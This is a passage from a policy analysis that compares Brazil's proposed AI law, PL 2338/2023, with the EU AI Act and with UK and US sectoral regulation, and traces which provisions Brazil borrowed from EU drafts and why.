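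Congress does have that authority. In June two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. In November Trahan proposed a weaker version, which would leave state laws in place if they protect people more than the federal law does. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differences between states to persist but sees a chance of a federal standard.

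Brazil is less likely to have this problem. Article 22 of its constitution reserves legislation on information technology and personal data to the federal government, so a state law imposing duties on AI developers would be open to challenge. The state of Goiás passed an AI law in 2025, but CMS describes it as a policy programme without a full enforcement system.

### Access to models before release

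A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order does not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

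The US government has therefore stopped the distribution of a model, which the UK government has no clear power to do. But export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and they contain no general test of whether a model is safe for the public. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Developers in the EU, by contrast, can read the articles under which the AI Office might restrict their models.

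### The three test cases in the UK and the US

Both countries regulate the bank that scores loan applicants. In the UK, the FCA can examine whether the bank treats borrowers properly, and the ICO how it uses their data. In the US, banking regulators supervise the bank, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination and requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. These rules apply to lending decisions however the software is classified, so they avoid the uncertainty in Brazil's Senate text about whether it is high-risk.

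The furniture manufacturer's hiring tool is a harder case because no UK regulator supervises recruitment as a whole. The ICO could investigate how the tool uses applicants' data, and the EHRC could act if it discriminates, but the EHRC is short of money. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012. She also described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. He could not have afforded to go to court without the EHRC's support.

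In the US, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces federal law against discrimination in hiring. But in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral practices that disadvantage one group, which is how a biased hiring tool is most likely to break the law. Applicants can still sue, and in *Mobley v. Workday* a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a supplier of screening software could be liable as an agent of the employers that use it. States could also act under their own laws, though in May Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based mainly on notices. EPIC says the change removed many testing requirements.

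Several bodies in the UK and the US could act on the hiring tool, but mostly after it has harmed an applicant, and applicants often do not know that software rejected them. PL 2338/2023 would require an assessment of the tool's effects, and the ANPD would enforce that requirement.

If a bank buys the same hiring tool, little changes in the UK or the US. The ICO, the EHRC and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission have authority over data or discrimination in any industry, so nobody has to decide whether the bank's "activity" is banking or hiring, as someone would in Brazil.

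The UK has no regulator that could order the developer of a general-purpose AI model to fix a dangerous capability before release. The AI Security Institute could test the model if the developer agreed. The ICO could investigate the personal data used to train it, but William Malcolm of the ICO accepted that there are "open questions" about regulating such models. In the US, the FTC could pursue misleading safety claims, California could enforce its reporting rules, and the Commerce Department could try export controls again.

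### Expertise and speed against gaps

The best argument for sectoral regulation is expertise. A regulator that has supervised lending for years knows how a credit model can fail and how that harms borrowers. Ofcom has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, who also know the services it regulates. A new AI regulator would have to learn about lending, medicine and broadcasting while competing for the same specialists.

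Sectoral regulators can also act without waiting for a new law. Ofcom could investigate Grok while Brazil's bill was in its third year in Congress and most of the EU's rules for high-risk AI did not yet apply. But regulators can do this only where existing law covers the problem. Stephenson noted that live facial recognition was first used in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into regulating it.

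Companies may also prefer a regulator they know and rules they already follow. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because a UK employer could still face both the ICO and the EHRC over one hiring tool.

Critics say the approach leaves too much uncovered. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned in 2023 that it was unclear who would apply the UK's principles in areas such as recruitment and policing (Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*). But Breeze told MPs and peers that he could not immediately think of anything that fell outside the remits of all three regulators giving evidence. Both can be right, because data protection law covers almost every use of AI that affects a person, but a regulator with authority over a tool may still have no rule requiring anyone to test it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights added that developers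 can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, although those businesses are often less able to find the faults.

A coordinator like the ANPD would solve only some of these problems. As residual regulator, it could take cases that had no regulator, which the UK's forum cannot do. But the missing duties have to come from legislation, so if Congress passed PL 6237/2025 alone, Brazil would have a coordinator but many of the same gaps as the UK. Coordination also would not help a regulator that lacks the money to investigate. Stephenson's first request was that the government fund existing regulators properly, including for joint work. Breeze was open to a coordinating body if it delegated to Ofcom the matters Ofcom understands.

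In banking and medicine, where regulators already have strong powers, the ANPD could easily become an extra layer of regulation. For its credit models, a bank might have to follow both the central bank's rules and the ANPD's general rules, and prepare two sets of documents. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the ANPD's general rules to the three subjects named in the Senate text (public information, impact assessments and incident reports) and by letting a sector regulator's equivalent procedure count as compliance. A bank could then file one incident report with the central bank, which would pass it to the ANPD.

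## How far Brazil follows Brussels

The SIA would rely on existing regulators, much as the UK and the US do, but many of the duties Brazil's regulators would enforce resemble those in EU law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect" and developed the idea in a 2020 book of that title. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules in other markets because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and de jure when other countries pass laws modelled on the EU's.

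EU rules would have a de facto effect in Brazil if companies gave Brazilian customers the safeguards they had built for the EU, even though no Brazilian law required it. Signs of a de jure effect would be drafters citing EU texts, or provisions that match them. A matching provision is weak evidence on its own, because any legislature worried about discrimination by AI would probably think to cover hiring. Shared wording is better evidence, especially if the wording is odd or out of date.

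Some of the wording that PL 2338/2023 shares with the EU AI Act comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Both texts follow its definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. CIPL, a data policy think tank with corporate members, had urged Brazil to use OECD terms so that its law would fit with those of other countries (CIPL, 2024).

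### The data protection precedent

Brazil has followed the EU before. It enacted its general data protection law, the LGPD, in August 2018, three months after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. Like the GDPR, the LGPD requires a legal basis for each use of personal data, gives people rights over their data and covers foreign companies that serve people in Brazil. Congress also adapted the model, providing ten legal bases instead of the GDPR's six, including one for the protection of credit. Fines under the LGPD are limited to 2 percent of a company's Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per infringement, while GDPR fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

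The immediate model for the AI bill's penalties is Brazil's own data protection law, the LGPD. The Senate's text repeats the LGPD's two limits on fines and most of its criteria for setting them. Other European ideas reached the bill through data protection law too. The algorithmic impact assessment resembles the LGPD's data protection impact report, which has a counterpart in the GDPR, and article 27 lets companies prepare the assessment and the report together.

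Pacheco's AI bill came from a commission of jurists that the Senate set up in February 2022. Its rapporteur was Laura Schertel Mendes, and its members included Bruno Bioni, Miriam Wimmer and Danilo Doneda, according to Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022). All four were data protection specialists, and Doneda had helped to draft the LGPD.

Brazil has less to gain from closely matching the AI Act than from matching the GDPR. Under the GDPR, personal data can flow freely from the EU to countries whose protection the European Commission judges adequate. The AI Act offers no comparable benefit.

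### What the drafters took from EU texts

The jurists said they drew on a wide range of sources. They received more than 100 submissions and held public hearings and international seminars, according to *Public note on the presentation of the Artificial Intelligence Bill* (Zanatta and Bioni, 2023). Their final report of December 2022 drew on OECD recommendations, among others, according to *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal* (Palhares and Villela, 2023). The justification attached to PL 2338/2023 also mentions a study of AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries.

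The bill's wording suggests more direct borrowing. Article 14 lists as high-risk any AI that lets police search large data sets, from different sources or in different formats, for patterns in crimes. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act listed the same use in nearly the same words. EU legislators deleted it before they passed the Act in 2024, but it is still in the text Gomes put to the Senate committee. The next item in article 14, on predicting offences, uses *pessoas singulares* for natural persons, which is the term in Portugal and in the Portuguese versions of EU laws. The term in Brazilian law is *pessoas naturais*, which the bill itself uses in most places. The phrase is hard to explain unless a drafter had an EU text at hand.

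Like the Commission's 2021 proposal, the Senate text bans only public authorities from social scoring, which means ranking people by their behaviour or personality. The final EU Act extends the ban to companies.

The Senate borrowed from the EU again after Pacheco introduced the bill in May 2023. Article 30 requires developers of general-purpose AI with systemic risk to document the risks they cannot remove, and to design their systems to reduce energy use, resource use and waste. The article applies whether the developer sells the system alone, builds it into a product or releases it as open source. These passages closely follow the negotiating position that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The final EU Act dropped the duty to design for lower energy use and requires developers only to document consumption.

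Like the EU's AI Act, Brazil's proposed law would ban a few uses of AI, put strict duties on high-risk ones and leave most others lightly regulated. Both texts ban AI that manipulates people into harm and restrict real-time biometric identification in public places. Both would require documentation, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems. The technology institute ITS Rio calls the two structures similar in its preliminary comparison of duties, *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025).

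The EU and Brazilian lists of banned and high-risk AI differ in places. The EU bans AI that infers emotions at work or in schools, while Brazil's Senate text treats emotion recognition as high-risk. Brazil would also ban autonomous weapons, which the EU Act does not regulate. The scope of that ban is unclear because article 1 of the Senate text exempts systems made and used only for national defence.

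### Where the bill departs from the EU Act

The most important departure is a chapter of rights for people affected by AI. Everyone would have the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system and to be protected from unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system could also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask a human to review it. An applicant rejected by the furniture manufacturer's hiring tool could use all three rights. The EU Act gives people a right to complain to a regulator and, for some high-risk decisions, a right to an explanation.

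The jurists' draft included this chapter, as the English translation of the Brazil Federal Senate's *Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023) confirms. The Senate later limited the right to an explanation to high-risk systems and made all three of the stronger rights depend on what technology allows. The chapter departs less from EU law as a whole, because the GDPR already lets people contest some fully automated decisions and ask for human intervention.

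Brazil also chose a different main check on high-risk systems. In the EU, a developer must carry out a conformity assessment before selling one. This assessment checks the system against requirements such as data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity, and for most stand-alone uses the developer does it itself. PL 2338/2023 would instead require an algorithmic impact assessment that covers benefits as well as risks and records the measures taken to reduce harm. The company would have to publish the assessment's conclusions, except for trade secrets. CIPL supported including benefits.

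*The Brussels Side-Effect* (Marco Almada and Anca Radu, 2024) gives a reason to prefer Brazil's choice. It argues that product safety law is poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights, so countries that copy the AI Act may also copy its weaknesses. For example, a hiring tool can be accurate and secure and still unfairly exclude a group of applicants. But the two systems overlap. The AI Act also requires public bodies and some companies, including banks that score borrowers, to assess effects on fundamental rights. Article 34 of the Senate text lets Brazilian regulators accredit outside bodies to carry out conformity assessments, though it does not require companies to use them.

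The impact assessment was also in the 2023 draft, but the Senate weakened the step that precedes it. The jurists wanted every developer to assess its system's level of risk before release. The Senate made this risk assessment voluntary, which Gomes defended as respect for economic freedom. A company that skips it may not realise that the high-risk duties apply.

The Senate added the requirement that AI developers pay copyright holders. The jurists' draft had no such requirement, though it included an exception that let researchers, libraries and similar bodies mine protected works for data. Under articles 62 to 65 of the Senate text, AI developers would have to disclose the protected works they used, respect an owner's refusal and pay for commercial use. Foreign owners living abroad would receive payment only if their country gave Brazilians equivalent rights.

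Artists campaigned for these rules, and Chico Buarque, Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres signed a letter to senators, Data Privacy Brasil reports. EU law goes less far. It lets copyright owners opt out of commercial data mining and requires developers of general-purpose models to summarise their training data, but does not require payment.

Bargaining left workers with less protection in Brazil's bill than in the EU Act. Versions of the bill from 2024 had rules on mass layoffs and gave workers a part in impact assessments. Gomes removed both in November 2024 at the request of the National Confederation of Industry, according to Data Privacy Brasil. For workers, the bill now only instructs regulators to write guidelines with the labour ministry. The EU Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace.

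Credit scoring, which DataGuidance records in the 2023 version, was also removed from the bill's list of high-risk uses. In December 2024, Gomes cited the support of several groups, including Febraban, the banks' federation. The banks had an obvious interest in the change, but Febraban's support does not prove that they obtained it.

The SIA also came from the 2024 negotiations. Companies in several industries wanted sector regulators to take the lead because they feared a powerful new agency. This is the clearest case of domestic causes shaping Brazil's design, although many EU countries have ended up dividing the work among regulators similarly.

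### The "Brazilian path" in the Chamber's hearings

The best record of how Brazilians have argued about foreign models since the Senate's vote comes from the Chamber of Deputies. Its special committee on AI held twelve hearings between May and September 2025, eleven of them with outside speakers. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025), written for Data Privacy Brasil, summarises each speech and classifies the speakers by sector.

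The researchers put the private sector's share at 33.1 percent, the government's at 27.7, civil society's at 21.6 and that of academics and technical experts at 15. These are averages of the shares at each hearing, and they do not add up to 100. The study's figures for each hearing give academics 17.6 percent, which brings the total to 100. The private sector's share is probably too low, because the researchers counted Conexis Brasil, which represents telecoms companies, as civil society at one hearing and did the same with associations of record labels and publishers at others. They acknowledge that the boundary between the two groups is unclear.

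Rodrigues and colleagues concluded that the hearings pointed to a Brazilian path, distinct from self-regulation in the US and a more centralised model in the EU. This is their interpretation of a divided debate. They recorded that some speakers thought copying foreign rules was the most efficient way to build digital sovereignty, while others wanted a national model. They anonymised the remarks and do not report how many speakers supported a Brazilian path. Data Privacy Brasil has a stake in the outcome, since its co-director, Bioni, helped to write the original draft and the organisation campaigned for the bill. The researchers state that their analysis does not represent its institutional position.

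The description of the EU system as centralised is only partly right. The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities oversee most other AI. The Senate's plan is more centralised in one respect, because the ANPD could audit high-risk AI in any sector, which the AI Office generally cannot do. The contrast with US self-regulation is also too simple now that several states impose duties on large developers.

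### Forecasts and verdicts

The most detailed forecast, Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predates the AI Act. They expected parts of the EU's rules to spread through companies and foreign laws. They thought legislators might copy the EU because its rules looked well made, because international bodies promoted them, because local companies already followed them, or because the EU attached conditions to trade. The first reason fits Brazil best. The jurists finished their draft before any company had to comply with the AI Act, so they cannot have copied the EU because local companies were already complying.

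The forecast of a de facto effect is harder to check, because most of the EU's duties for high-risk systems have not started and companies have little to extend to Brazil yet. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect most likely for products such as medical devices and some tools for managing workers, which large companies sell in many countries, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. The EU's duties for general-purpose models are further along. Anyone in Brazil can read a training summary that a developer publishes for the EU, but a Brazilian regulator could not fine the developer for leaving something out.

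Some analysts see Brazil mainly as an imitator. *The Brazilian Bill of Law on Artificial Intelligence*, a memo of November 2023, called the bill "largely inspired by European legislation". *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) said that Brazil, Canada and South Korea had modelled their bills on the EU's. Park, a law professor in Seoul, objects to the EU model because, he argues, it applies the same duties to all high-risk AI. A self-driving car mainly threatens safety, while a hiring tool mainly threatens fairness, yet both fall under the same rules. His objection is stronger against the 2023 draft than against the Senate text, which lets sectoral authorities relax or waive duties that make little sense in their fields.

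Others see Brazil's approach as a mixture. *Governança da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Hungria, 2025), a University of Brasília dissertation on Brazilian policy from 2017 to 2024, found a hybrid model that combines global ethical principles with incentives for local technology. *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023*, by Batista (2025), a professor at the business school Insper, presented Brazil to deputies as an alternative to both the EU's Act and the technical recommendations of the US. "Hybrid" is a fair description of the Senate text, but support for local industry is weak evidence of independence from Brussels, since the EU Act also has test schemes and concessions for small companies.

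Business speakers at the 2025 hearings criticised the bill as rigid and costly, especially for new developers. Yet two of their proposals would have brought it closer to EU law. Technology companies wanted a rule close to the EU's, under which copyright owners would opt out electronically instead of licensing their works in advance. Business representatives also asked that companies following recognised technical standards be presumed to comply with the law. The AI Act has such a presumption for its own official standards. They therefore objected to particular duties, some of which Brazil had added itself.

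### Whether the EU's retreat has changed the debate

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, two months after the last hearing, so Brazilian complaints about rigidity came before the EU's decision to delay and simplify its rules. The reported reasons for the Chamber's delays in 2026 were domestic. There is little sign so far that events in Brussels changed anyone's position.

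The argument that Brazil must hurry to match Europe is weaker now that Europe's own rules for high-risk AI will not apply for another year. But the EU has only postponed those duties, so the delay is a stronger argument for giving Brazilian regulators time to prepare than for dropping the duties. The Chamber also has reason to compare the Senate text with the current EU Act line by line, because some passages that Brazil borrowed, such as the one on crime data, come from drafts that the EU later changed.
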